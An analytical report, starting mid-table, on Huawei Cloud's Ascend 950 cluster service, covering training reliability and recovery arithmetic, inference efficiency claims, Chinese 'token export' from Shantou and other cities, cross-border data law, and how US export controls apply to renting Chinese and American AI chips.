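| 16,000 | 8 | 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 16% |

The insurer's 32-day run on 1,024 chips would take about one day longer. Most of that day would be spent saving progress and repeating lost work, so cutting recovery time from 10 minutes to five would shorten the run by less than an hour and a half. On the largest cluster, recovery accounts for a third of the lost time.

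Saving checkpoints faster reduces lost time at every cluster size. Many systems first copy a checkpoint to ordinary memory, then write it to storage while training continues. If this reduced the interruption to 10 seconds, the 16,000-chip cluster would lose about 10% of its time, down from 16%. Storage also affects how quickly a job restarts, because thousands of chips need their part of the checkpoint at once. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践*, a paper on a Chinese cluster with 18,432 NPUs, reports that a better storage protocol halved the time needed to recover from a checkpoint.

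### What 40 days and 10 minutes could mean

The press release does not give the size of the cluster behind these claims, and their value depends mainly on that size. The system that TechNode described in September has 1,024 chips, but Huawei has not said that it tested or rents out clusters of that size. When it introduced AICS in June, Huawei (2026) said that the service supports clusters of more than 100,000 cards. At Meta's rate, a cluster that large would fail about 48 times a day. Recovering for 10 minutes after each failure would take up a third of the day, not counting time spent repeating lost work. A 10-minute recovery is good enough for a single SuperPoD but far too slow for the largest clusters that Huawei advertises, unless its hardware fails much less often than Meta's did or the software fixes most faults in seconds.

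The 40 days could mean that the cluster runs for 40 days without any interruption. This is hard to believe for a large cluster. At Meta's rate, only about 50 chips could average 40 days between interruptions. A 1,024-chip cluster would have about 20 in that time, and if they came at random, its chance of having none would be

e^(−20) = 2 in a billion

For a 50% chance of a run without failures, Huawei's chips and links would have to be about 29 times as reliable as Meta's. Huawei says it has made its optical links 100 times more reliable, but links are only one of many causes of failure.

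More probably, "stable" means that the software fixes faults automatically and the job continues. Twenty recoveries of 10 minutes each would stop the cluster for a little over three hours in 40 days, which most customers would accept. It could also mean that, once every 40 days on average, the software fails to fix a fault and an engineer has to step in. With 20 faults in that period, the software would be handling 95% of them. The 2024 announcement's phrase "uninterrupted" training fits the first reading better, but the announcement also gave the same 10-minute recovery time, which a cluster that never stopped would not need.

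It is also unclear when the 10 minutes start. Huawei's manual measures repair time from the moment a fault occurs, which is the fairest method. If the service instead counts from when it detects the fault, a job could hang for some time before the count begins. A job that is running again after 10 minutes may still need another half hour to return to the point it had reached before the fault.

Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) has published a slower result that is easier to interpret. It says its system, running on a cluster of about 10,000 Chinese-made chips, detects five kinds of fault within one minute, locates them within five and resumes training within 15. Another engineer could use the published details to repeat the test. The models are two versions of Meta's Llama, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and the training text is a set of English Wikipedia articles. The settings in the script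 divide the work into 256 × 4 × 9 parts, which implies 9,216 chips.

The press release mentions no compensation if the service misses its targets. In June, Huawei gave an availability figure of 99.95% for AICS as an online service, which allows for about 4.4 hours of downtime a year. That figure appears to cover inference, where the operator can send requests to other machines when one fails, so a customer can learn little from it about how reliable a month-long training run would be.

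### What the 20% compares

Huawei has not said which model the 20% gain applies to, how long the prompts were, how fast each user received text, or which service it used as a baseline. On CloudMatrix384, output per chip varied more than threefold depending on how quickly each user needed the text. A 20% gain is small compared with that variation, so the comparison means little unless both systems ran under the same conditions.

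The most likely baseline is the service that runs on CloudMatrix384 and its 910C chips. AICS itself dates only from June, and Huawei was probably already describing the Ascend 950 then. Its figures were 200 exaflops from 100,000 cards, or 2 petaflops per card, which is more than twice the peak of a 910C and exactly the FP4 peak listed for the Ascend 950 on the roadmap.

If so, the gain is about what the hardware alone should deliver. The 950DT has 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, and bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip generates text. Xu's projections in 2025 also implied about 24% more inference per chip. But Huawei credits the improvement to "coordinated optimization across scheduling, cache, and algorithms". Either the software adds little, or the baseline already includes the new chip, or the service uses the 950PR. The 950PR has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so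 generating text 20% faster on it would require large gains from software.

Huawei has not said which version of the 950 is in AICS. The SuperPoD on its product page uses the 950DT, which makes that version more likely, at least for training. An operator could also use both, with 950PRs to process prompts. The version matters more to a customer than the 20%, because a 950DT can generate text about two and a half times as fast as a 950PR when few users share it.

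In June, Huawei promised that AICS would have a delay of less than 10 milliseconds per token and handle 5 million tokens a second on 1,000 cards, or 5,000 per card. Huawei's engineers measured 1,943 tokens a second on each 910C when generating text and 5,655 when processing prompts. Without knowing which kind of token Huawei counted in June, nobody can tell whether 5,000 is a large improvement over the 910C or none.

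### How software gets more from the same chip

A 20% gain in output from software alone is quite plausible, because the chip only has to do the same work in one-sixth less time.

Scheduling can save that much by keeping chips busy. Suppose a chip processes four requests together, with answers of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. If it takes no new requests until the longest answer is finished, it runs for 1,000 steps and generates 1,600 tokens, when it could have generated 4,000. A better scheduler starts the next request as soon as any answer ends. Most modern serving software already does this, so a new version's savings have to come from something else.

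Operators can process prompts and generate answers on separate chips, as Huawei's engineers did in their 2025 test, so that a long prompt doesn't hold up everyone waiting for the next word. 智东西's *通信墙不破，AI Agent算力不立！华为超节点“黑科技”详解* (2026) explains that they can also split the generation stage, running attention and the rest of each layer on different chips. The scheduler then has to balance the groups, because a shortage of chips for one stage leaves those for the other idle.

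Schedulers can also share chips between customers or tasks. In June, Huawei introduced CCE VolcanoNext, a scheduling engine that puts training and inference in one pool and gathers scattered free chips into usable blocks. The insurer's claims arrive mostly in office hours, so it could use its chips at night to adapt the model to new documents. If two servers each have four free chips, a job that needs eight in one server can't start until the scheduler moves other work off one of them. Huawei claims the engine improves resource use by more than 30%, but again doesn't describe the test.

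Caching saves work that the chips have already done. Each of the insurer's prompts has 3,000 tokens, and perhaps 2,000 of them are the same instructions and policy terms every time. If the system keeps the key-value cache for that shared part, it has to process only the remaining 1,000. Suppose reading prompts normally takes a quarter of the chips' time. Caching removes two-thirds of that quarter:

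2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6

1 ÷ (1 − 1/6) = 1.2

This alone gives 20% more output. An insurer whose prompts had nothing in common would gain nothing from it.

Better algorithms could help too. In Huawei's 2025 test, the model predicted one token ahead, and the engineers assumed that 70% of the predictions were right, so each step produced 1.7 tokens on average. At 90%, each step would produce 1.9 tokens, or 12% more.

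All these savings depend on the customer's workload and on who runs the serving software. A customer who rents bare chips and brings its own software may get none of Huawei's improvements. A customer can reliably check the savings only by running a sample of real requests on both services at the same speed per user and comparing the cost per token as well as the output per chip.

### Memory storage and ready models

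Some of the savings from caching will depend on Context Memory Storage (CMS), which Zhou announced at the same event. CMS was not ready for the overseas launch. According to 华尔街见闻, Huawei Cloud will offer it from the first quarter of 2027.

Huawei designed CMS for AI agents, programs in which a model works through many steps and uses other software. An agent may return to the same documents for days, and its key-value cache grows with everything it reads. A 1,024-chip SuperPoD has at most about 300 terabytes of memory, which many users share. CMS adds space on the scale of petabytes, or thousands of terabytes. Huawei says the accelerators can access it directly, and the system can move caches between faster and slower memory.

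Suppose an agent at the insurer handles a disputed claim with a file of 100,000 tokens and picks it up again the next morning. With a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, reading the file again takes at least

2 × (37 × 10^9) × 100,000 = 7.4 × 10^15 operations

or 7.4 seconds of a chip's time at 1 petaflops. If the cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, it fills 7 gigabytes, and storage that delivers 10 gigabytes a second could return it in 0.7 seconds. The chip could spend the time it saves on other users. But if the storage were ten times slower, loading the cache would take about as long as reading the file again.

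The speed of CMS therefore matters as much as its size. Huawei claims twice the capacity of comparable products and 50% faster reading, but it doesn't name the products or give the reading speed in gigabytes per second. A customer who signed up on November 30 can't count on these savings yet, and one whose requests are mostly short and unrelated may never need CMS.

Cluster customers can use Model-as-a-Service, Huawei Cloud's service for calling ready models, for work that doesn't justify renting chips. The insurer could run its own Thai claims model on a cluster and pay by the token for an occasional translation or image. In September, the company MiniMax demonstrated a model on the service that handles several kinds of media. Customers can also let Huawei's software choose a model for each request, prioritizing quality, efficiency or a balance of the two. Huawei says this reduces the cost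 of calls by 20% on average and picks the right model more than 95% of the time, but it doesn't explain how it determines the right model. An insurer that has to justify its claims decisions would do better to choose and test one model itself, since automatic routing could send two similar claims to different models.

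## Ways of selling Chinese computing abroad

A Chinese company can sell AI computing to foreigners in three ways: it can sell them servers, install servers in data centres it runs abroad, or let them use servers in China over submarine cables. Huawei has not said where it keeps the Ascend 950 chips for its overseas AICS customers.

| | Servers sold to a foreign owner | Servers in a Huawei Cloud region abroad | Servers in China |
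|---|---|---|---|
| Do chips leave China? | yes, for good | yes, but Huawei still owns them | no |
| Where does the data go? | to the owner's building | to the country that hosts the region | to China |
| Network delay | lowest | under 11 milliseconds within Thailand | about 33 milliseconds from Singapore |
| Who controls the hardware? | the owner, who needs Huawei for parts and software | Huawei Cloud, under the host country's laws | a Chinese operator, under Chinese laws |

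The shortage of chips is a reason to keep them in China, where an operator can reassign them between domestic and foreign customers from hour to hour. Office hours in São Paulo run from 8 p.m. to 5 a.m. Chinese time, so Brazilian companies could use machines that Chinese companies leave idle overnight. Thailand is only an hour behind China, so Thai companies would want the chips at the same time as Chinese companies.

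### Malaysia's announcement of May 2025

On May 19, 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said that her country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale". It would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2025). The project belonged to Skyvast, a Malaysian company, whose cloud started with eight Ascend chips, as many as Huawei puts in a single server. Skyvast and a Chinese partner, Leadyo, planned to reach 3,000 chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project allegedly using Huawei*. Other reports counted 3,000 servers, or about 24,000 chips. The smaller number is more plausible because the project started with only eight chips.

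The US Commerce Department had warned companies about using Ascend chips the week before. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the full Chinese stack is here". On May 20 Teo's office withdrew her remarks without explanation. The trade ministry then called the project a private initiative outside any agreement between governments, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025).

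Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. But a month earlier, Malaysia's digital ministry had publicised a memorandum in which Huawei's Malaysian business and Skyvast agreed to promote a "sovereign AI cloud" using Ascend chips. Nobody has explained where Skyvast got its eight chips. Huawei's denial could still be true if they were on loan or came through another company.

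Malaysia had a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington. According to Developing Telecoms, it exported $16.2 billion worth of chips to the United States in 2024, and it was negotiating over American tariffs at the time of the withdrawal. Fortune (2025) suggested that American pressure could leave buyers with a choice between Nvidia and Huawei. The withdrawal shows how quickly a public purchase of even a few chips can become a diplomatic problem, but it doesn't show that Malaysian companies had rejected the hardware.

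Some private buyers in the region now exclude Chinese suppliers. The Vietnamese group Stavian is helping to develop an American-backed submarine cable, costing about $400 million, between Malaysia, Vietnam, Singapore and Thailand. According to *US-backed SEA data cable to pick NEC or Alcatel as supplier* (2026), the backers barred Chinese companies from bidding. Stavian also promises that no Chinese company will provide key technology for the data centres it plans at the Vietnamese end of the cable. But Vietnam as a whole has not taken a side, since it gave Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, contracts for parts of its 5G network in 2025.

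### Huawei Cloud's regions abroad

Huawei Cloud can offer Ascend chips abroad without finding a foreign company willing to own them. Huawei Cloud says it was selling tokens from open-source models in Hong Kong by January 2026. Malaysian Business' *Huawei Cloud MaaS grand launch across Asia Pacific* counts five regions and 18 availability zones in Huawei Cloud's Asia-Pacific network outside mainland China, and mentions a "local cloud" partnership in Malaysia. It also reports that iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-technology company and a customer in Singapore, got resources within two weeks for training a language model and trained for 60 days without interruption. That is longer than the 40 days Huawei advertises for the new service, but it is unclear how large the job was, which chips it used and where they were.

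In June 2026, Mark Chen, president of Huawei Cloud Latin America, said the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips for its services there. He gave no date and described the 950 as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In October, Huawei Cloud presented its AI infrastructure and four priorities for Brazil at a summit there, but its summary of the event does not mention Ascend.

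Huawei Cloud began offering its AI Cluster Service (AICS) to Thai customers in July 2026, as part of a package for AI agents that AAP describes as "now available for Thailand". FutureCIO (2026) identifies it as a version based on UnifiedBus, which both the 950 and the older 910C systems use, so the name does not establish which chip Thai customers were getting. The word "available" also does not show where the hardware is. Huawei Cloud has three availability zones in Thailand and a domestic network with a delay of less than 11 milliseconds, according to a press release on the Thai site newswit (2026), but a customer in Bangkok could order a cluster through the Thai business and receive computing from Hong Kong or mainland China.

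A month later, Huawei launched a similar package in Nigeria and advertised data residency, meaning customers' data stays in the country. Huawei can keep that promise for AI work only if the accelerators are in Nigeria as well. A company that chooses the local cloud for this reason needs to know where the model runs, as well as where the files are stored.

### How Shantou sells tokens

Shantou, a port in Guangdong province, has the best-documented business running AI models in China for foreign users. Chinese officials call this token export (词元出海). According to China Daily's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026), the servers and electricity stay in China, and foreign users receive the models' answers through an interface in their own software.

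*Shantou Drives AI Token Export Boom* (2026), which Alwihda Info reprinted from People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, describes a sale of Chinese computing abroad. A user in Singapore asks a toy for a fairy tale. The toy sends the spoken request to a computing centre in Shantou, which recognises the speech, writes a story and returns the audio. Five stories used about 100,000 tokens at 2 yuan per million, so the session cost 0.2 yuan, or about three US cents.

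This business has to satisfy rules on cross-border data in both China and the user's country. In April 2025 the Chinese government approved a pilot scheme in Shantou for what it calls processing incoming data (来数加工). The name plays on an older kind of trade, in which Chinese factories assembled imported materials and exported the products. 南方周末's *日均650亿Token出海* (2026) explains the steps. A request arrives over a dedicated line and enters a zone with no physical connection to China's public internet. A model there processes it, the answer leaves by submarine cable, and the operator does not keep the request. By September, 132 companies had permission to work this way.

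The Ascend 950DT cluster in Shantou opened on November 13, 2026. According to IT之家's *全国首个昇腾 950DT 词元出海算力集群在汕头启用* (2026), which relays the city government's announcement, China Telecom provides the building and network and Huawei provides the computing equipment. A local company, Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, invests in the project and runs it, so it takes the commercial risk, whereas Huawei Cloud runs AICS itself. The cluster is beside China Telecom's cable landing station, whose cables carry more than half of mainland China's outbound submarine capacity.

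The announcement does not give the number of chips. In September a vice-president of Tianyima told 南方周末 that the company planned to spend 1 billion yuan in 2026 on a "token factory" with 2,000 petaflops of computing. The sum matches ServerNews' figure for the Shantou cluster, so this is probably the same project. How many chips that means depends on the number format:

2,000 ÷ 0.49 petaflops (16-bit) = about 4,100 chips

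2,000 ÷ 0.92 petaflops (FP8) = about 2,200 chips

Another cluster in the province suggests that local officials measure petaflops at 16-bit precision. The city of Shaoguan opened it in July with 11,520 Ascend chips totaling 9,000 petaflops, according to 中国新闻网's *大湾区首个昇腾万卡智算集群在广东韶关上线* (2026). That is 0.78 petaflops per chip, which matches the 16-bit peak of a 910C. If Tianyima measures the same way, it needs 4,100 950DTs, which at September's price of 250,000 yuan each would use up its entire budget and leave nothing for the network. Either Tianyima pays less for its chips, or it measures in FP8 and is buying about half as many. The company had installed just over 300 petaflops by early September, so the cluster may also have opened well short of its planned size.

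### What the token trade earns

Shantou's daily traffic grew from about 100 million tokens in April to 100 billion by autumn. Growth since then is hard to judge. 南方周末 gave 65 billion on September 23, while 南方+'s *“从无到有”到“日均破千亿”* (2026) gave more than 100 billion a day later. The city was still using that figure in November. Officials also cite foreign demand for 3 trillion tokens a day, but IT之家 cautions that this is registered demand, not actual use.

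At the toy's price of 2 yuan per million, 100 billion tokens a day would bring in 200,000 yuan a day, or about $11 million a year. An official of the Shantou zone put the market price at $3 per million, about ten times as much, which would bring in about $110 million a year. Some of the tokens bring in no revenue. Li Wenyi (黎文毅), a trader who set up a company in Shantou to sell Chinese models in Vietnam, mostly gives them away to customers there so that they get used to the service.

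The traffic is also small compared with the worldwide use of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese models handled 40.48 trillion tokens in one week of August, or about 5.8 trillion a day. Shantou's 100 billion is less than 2% of that. Foreign companies can run open-source Chinese models on servers anywhere, so their popularity doesn't guarantee business for data centres in China.

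People's Daily reports that electricity costing 0.5 yuan becomes tokens worth 11 yuan, a 22-fold increase. This leaves out the chips. Suppose that a 950DT costs 250,000 yuan, lasts four years and uses 1.6 kilowatts including its share of the other equipment:

Chip: 250,000 ÷ (4 × 8,760 hours) = 7.1 yuan an hour

Electricity: 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 yuan an hour

Income at 11 yuan per kilowatt-hour: 1.6 × 11 = 17.6 yuan an hour

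The chip costs nine times as much as its electricity. Tianyima would have to sell 45% of the chip's possible output to cover these two costs, before paying for the network, the building and staff. Shantou's offshore wind farms may help Tianyima advertise green tokens, but cheap power lowers the total cost only slightly, and keeping the chips busy matters much more.

Public money also helps. Under a draft policy, Shantou's city government would pay up to 40% of the computing costs of local companies that develop AI toys, short dramas and digital employees, capped at 1 million yuan a year per company. A toymaker estimates that it pays over 30% less for computing from Shantou than it would overseas. Buyers planning on such prices for several years would need to know how much of the saving depends on subsidies.

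Many of the customers described so far are Chinese companies with business abroad, such as toy exporters and a Chinese-owned fibre-optic company in Vietnam that uses a dedicated line from China Unicom. These companies already deal with Chinese suppliers and regulators. It is harder to know whether a foreign company, such as an insurer in Bangkok, would send its claims to Shantou for processing. Shantou hopes to reach such customers through overseas Chinese business networks and the foreign sales offices of China's three state telecoms carriers. In September the carriers agreed to pool their networks, overseas data centres and customers for the token trade.

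### Nanning and other cities

Runjian, a company based in the Guangxi region next to Vietnam, launched its own "token factory" in July 2026. Its data centre in Nanning, the regional capital, uses green electricity and a dedicated line to Southeast Asia that the city obtained in June, according to *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?* (富, 2026), an article for the state-run China Economic Net. Like Tianyima, Runjian keeps the machines, runs the models and sells the output.

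Shantou has better cables than Nanning, which is inland but only a few hundred kilometres from Hanoi. Guangxi also has plenty of hydropower. Runjian, too, started with foreign institutions, signing agreements at the launch with partners including Malaysia's National Aerospace and Defence Industries and the head of a research centre at Indonesia's national research agency. These agreements are not purchases, and 富 gives no figures for Runjian's token sales, so the evidence of actual use is stronger for Shantou.

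Shaoguan and Shanghai's Lingang district want the same business. Shaoguan has approval for the data-processing pilot and plans to sell computing to Southeast Asia, though it built its new Ascend cluster mainly to train Chinese models. Lingang has received requests from Cambodia to process cultural data about Angkor for game and film studios, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai FTZ's Lingang Special Area to Become Global Hub for Token Services*. A Lingang official says customers pay in China, so the tax revenue stays in China.

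Southeast Asian companies have practical reasons to consider these offers. Indonesia had about 274 megawatts of data centres in late 2025, against a government target of more than 2,000 by 2029. American export restrictions have lengthened the wait for advanced accelerators in Vietnam from eight weeks to 26. With token export, a company can start with a small bill and no chips of its own. But 富 notes that buying tokens doesn't add data centres to the region or train people to build AI systems. Governments that want a domestic industry may therefore prefer projects such as Indosat's $200 million computing centre in Indonesia, even if they cost more and depend on American chips.

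### Does distance matter?

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Shantou is about 2,800 kilometres from Singapore in a straight line, so the fastest possible round trip takes

2 × 2,800 ÷ 200,000 = 0.028 seconds, or 28 milliseconds

China Telecom gives the delay as 32.7 milliseconds. If that is the round trip, the fibre is about 3,270 kilometres long, which is reasonable for a cable that has to go around coasts. If it were the time in one direction, the cable would be more than twice the straight-line distance.

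Generating an answer takes far longer than sending it over the cable. With a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, a 950DT needs at least 4.6 seconds to generate a 500-token answer. At 20 tokens a second, a common speed on a busy system, the same answer takes 25 seconds. The cable adds less than 1% to either time, and the user waits for it only once, because later tokens can travel while the model is still generating the rest.

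The delay adds up when an AI agent calls the model many times and waits for software in the customer's office after each call, but fifty such calls would add only 1.6 seconds to a task that probably takes minutes. Even Brazil is close enough for most purposes. A straight cable from Shantou to São Paulo would be about 18,300 kilometres, and a signal would take 0.18 seconds to go there and back, though a real route might take twice that.

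Data centres in Thailand can therefore shorten the delay for a Thai customer by perhaps 20 or 30 milliseconds, which few people would notice in a written answer. Delay matters more in a conversation with a toy, where even a half-second pause feels unnatural, but most of that pause would still come from recognising speech and generating the reply.

Training requires the customer to move much more data, though only once. A set of 60 terabytes on a line that carries 10 gigabits a second takes

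60 × 10^12 bytes × 8 = 4.8 × 10^14 bits

4.8 × 10^14 ÷ 10^10 = 48,000 seconds, or 13.3 hours

On a 1-gigabit line it would take five and a half days. At four bytes per token, the Bangkok insurer's 2 trillion tokens would take up only about 8 terabytes and cross the faster line in under two hours. The finished model, at two bytes per parameter, is 140 gigabytes and could be sent back in two minutes. These times hardly matter compared with a 32-day training run. If the law and its customers allow the data to go to China, the insurer can train there as easily as in Bangkok.

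### Who can read the data

南方周末 and 富 both describe buyers and sellers who worry about where the data goes. More countries in Southeast Asia are introducing data-residency rules, and a company that breaks them can face legal trouble in its own country even if the Chinese operator keeps the data secure. Insurance claims contain medical records and bank details, which governments often protect most strictly.

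Chinese law is a separate concern. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval, so a Thai court might struggle to get evidence that the Chinese authorities could demand. Data in a Huawei Cloud region outside China is also subject to local law, but the Chinese authorities may still be able to demand it because a Chinese company runs the machines. Customers of American providers face a similar problem, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that those companies control in other countries.

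Token sellers respond to privacy concerns first by pointing to the dedicated line and the closed zone. The line makes requests harder for outsiders to intercept, and the zone keeps foreign data separate from China's domestic internet. The operator can still read the data, because its chips have to process it in readable form. The promise not to keep requests is more useful, since nobody can later demand a file that no longer exists. A buyer would need an independent inspection to be sure the operator keeps this promise, including in its error logs and backups.

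Deletion also rules out the savings from reusing a key-value cache, which Huawei's planned memory storage service would keep for days. The cache contains information from the customer's text, so keeping it means storing customer data in China.

Data can't be deleted after each answer when the job is training. The insurer's claims would have to stay near the chips for all 32 days, and the finished model might be able to repeat parts of them. Shantou's arrangement for tokens is therefore little help to a company that rents an AICS cluster in China to train on private records.

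Shantou officials say they started with toys, online shopping and short dramas because these mostly involve ordinary commercial data. That is doubtful for toys, because a child's recorded voice is personal data under many countries' laws. Yuan Fei, co-founder of a Shantou company that makes electronics for AI toys, told 南方周末 that manufacturers selling to Europe would have to separate out private data, process it locally and send only the rest to Shantou. The insurer could do something similar by replacing names and policy numbers before it sends a claim, but a detailed account of an accident or illness may still identify the person.

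Runjian offers to install systems on the customer's premises. This addresses concerns about data location better than any line or contract, provided Runjian's engineers can't reach the systems from China. But the hardware has to leave China, the customer has to house and power it, and if it contains Ascend chips, the customer faces the same American pressure that Malaysia did.

Runjian's chief AI security scientist, Chu Ge, also said the company is working on encryption that would let it process a request without being able to read it. This sounds like homomorphic encryption, in which a computer does arithmetic on encrypted numbers and only the customer can decrypt the result. The method works, but it usually makes large calculations thousands of times slower. With a slowdown of just 1,000 times, the insurer would wait almost an hour and a half for an answer that normally takes 5 seconds.

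## American and Chinese export rules that bear on a foreign customer

A foreign company that rents Ascend 950 chips has to consider both American and Chinese export rules. American officials say their rules cover Ascend chips anywhere in the world, and in May 2025 they warned companies against using the chips. A second American rule, from November 2026, concerns American chips and affects Huawei's foreign customers mainly by making those chips harder to get. China has proposed controls on exports of AI technology, but they would mostly not apply to rented computing.

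### How American law reaches a Chinese chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, claims authority over Ascend chips made in China, even though export rules usually apply to goods that leave a country and these chips have never been in the United States. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) explains why.

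The US Bureau of Industry and Security considers any advanced AI chip from a Chinese designer likely to be subject to its export rules, even if a Chinese factory made it, because Chinese chipmakers still rely on American design software and machines. The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to certain goods made abroad with particular American software or technology, or with equipment derived from it.

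If BIS is right, Huawei needed an American licence to send its design files to the foundry, and the foundry needed one to hand over the finished chips. Huawei's place on the Entity List created a further licence requirement. BIS argues that without these licences, the design or production of the chip probably broke American law.

General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, order, finance, store, transport, lend, use or service a controlled item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The rule therefore also covers anyone who handles the chip later, including a new owner, if they have that knowledge.

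*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that "knowledge" here includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, writes that before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS applied the prohibition mostly to companies that reported their own illegal exports. After the invasion, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of its rules, so that nobody who serviced one could plead ignorance. Similarly, BIS gave the whole industry the knowledge that the prohibition requires when it announced in the Ascend guidance that the chips were probably made illegally.

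Penalties include fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. BIS advises companies to ask their supplier to confirm that licences covered both the transfer of the design to the foundry and the return of the chips. A foreign customer, such as an insurer in Bangkok, would have to ask Huawei, which almost certainly doesn't have these American licences.

BIS promises not to act against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, for instance by taking it apart. BIS wrote this promise for tests of individual chips, so it may not protect a company that rents a cluster for a week to measure its speed. It would not protect a trial that also produced something the company wanted to use.

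### The revised wording and the missing 950

When BIS announced the guidance on May 13, 2025, its press release said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. BIS soon replaced that sentence with a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. The new wording leaves open the possibility that a chip was made legally or that its user did not know of a violation. The guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad".

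The guidance names three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Huawei had not yet announced the 950 when BIS issued the guidance, and BIS does not appear to have added it since. But BIS describes the list as illustrative, and the warning covers every Chinese-designed chip that meets the technical thresholds of a category called 3A090. *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, also notes this.

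The main limit uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, BIS multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number, and takes the highest result across all formats. A data-centre chip falls into the category at 4,800. From Huawei's own specifications:

950DT on the roadmap: 1,000 × 8 bits = 8,000

950DT in the SuperPoD: 486 × 16 bits = 7,776

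950PR on the Atlas 350 card: 425 × 16 bits = 6,800

Every version of the Ascend 950, including the cheaper 950PR, far exceeds the limit, so BIS could apply the guidance as written to all of them. A customer could still dispute how a particular chip was made, but would gain little by pointing out that the list stops at the 910D and doesn't name the 950.

### Whether renting counts as use

The guidance doesn't mention cloud computing, so AICS customers can't be sure whether the prohibition applies to them.

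In ordinary language, a company that rents a cluster uses its chips, because it loads its own program onto them and may run them at full load for weeks. Even if a court held that renting is not use, the list of forbidden acts also includes "order" and "finance", which might cover a rental contract. Another law firm's reading, Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, confirms that the prohibition extends to people outside the United States.

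BIS officials have also interpreted the prohibition broadly. According to Lichtenbaum, they told industry groups that most activities connected with these chips would raise a problem, including supplying a part for someone else to build into an Ascend server. They would also treat updating software that supports the chip as servicing it. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, because a parts supplier arguably does nothing to the chip itself. His objection is less useful to a customer that rents a cluster, because the customer's own program runs on the chip.

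The renter's best argument, based on past BIS opinions, is that it receives a service and never receives a chip. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But those opinions address whether a provider exports anything when a foreigner logs in to its machines. General Prohibition 10 forbids use as well as export, so a rental that is legal under the opinions could still breach it.

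A narrower argument is that the regulations elsewhere define "use" as operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing an item, and a cloud customer at most operates it. However, that definition is meant for controls on technical know-how, and a court might well give the word its everyday meaning here.

A company that buys tokens has a better case than one that rents a cluster, because it sends text to a model on hardware that the seller chooses and may change without notice. The buyer may honestly not know that the model runs on an Ascend chip. Huawei Cloud's English announcement of the latest AICS didn't name the chip, but a customer can't rely on that omission for long. Press reports have identified the chip, and under American rules officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate effort to avoid learning the facts.

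A careful lawyer would probably treat renting a cluster as covered and buying tokens as uncertain. BIS could settle both questions with a short piece of guidance. Until it does, the uncertainty deters customers who have much to lose, and BIS doesn't have to defend its interpretation in court.

### The November 2026 rule on American chips

Chinese companies cannot freely import Nvidia's best chips, so many rent them in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters or a parent in mainland China or Macau, even if the company operates elsewhere. Lawyers regarded this as a clarification of existing rules (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The guidance covered companies that receive chips, but did not settle whether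 a Chinese company can rent them from a foreign owner.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, restricts the renting of computing power by companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such companies a significant amount of computing. BIS will decide on applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show users of shops and social media.

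"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm. Using Nvidia's peak speeds, a data centre would reach that amount with roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = 760 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = 220 B300s

12,000,000 ÷ 140,000 = 86 Rubins

Operators can therefore rent a few servers to a Chinese company without a new licence, but they need one to rent it two 72-chip racks of Rubins. They can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several small sites, because BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources and workloads.

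The rule also applies to changes after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts supplying significant computing to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that did so before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether those earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

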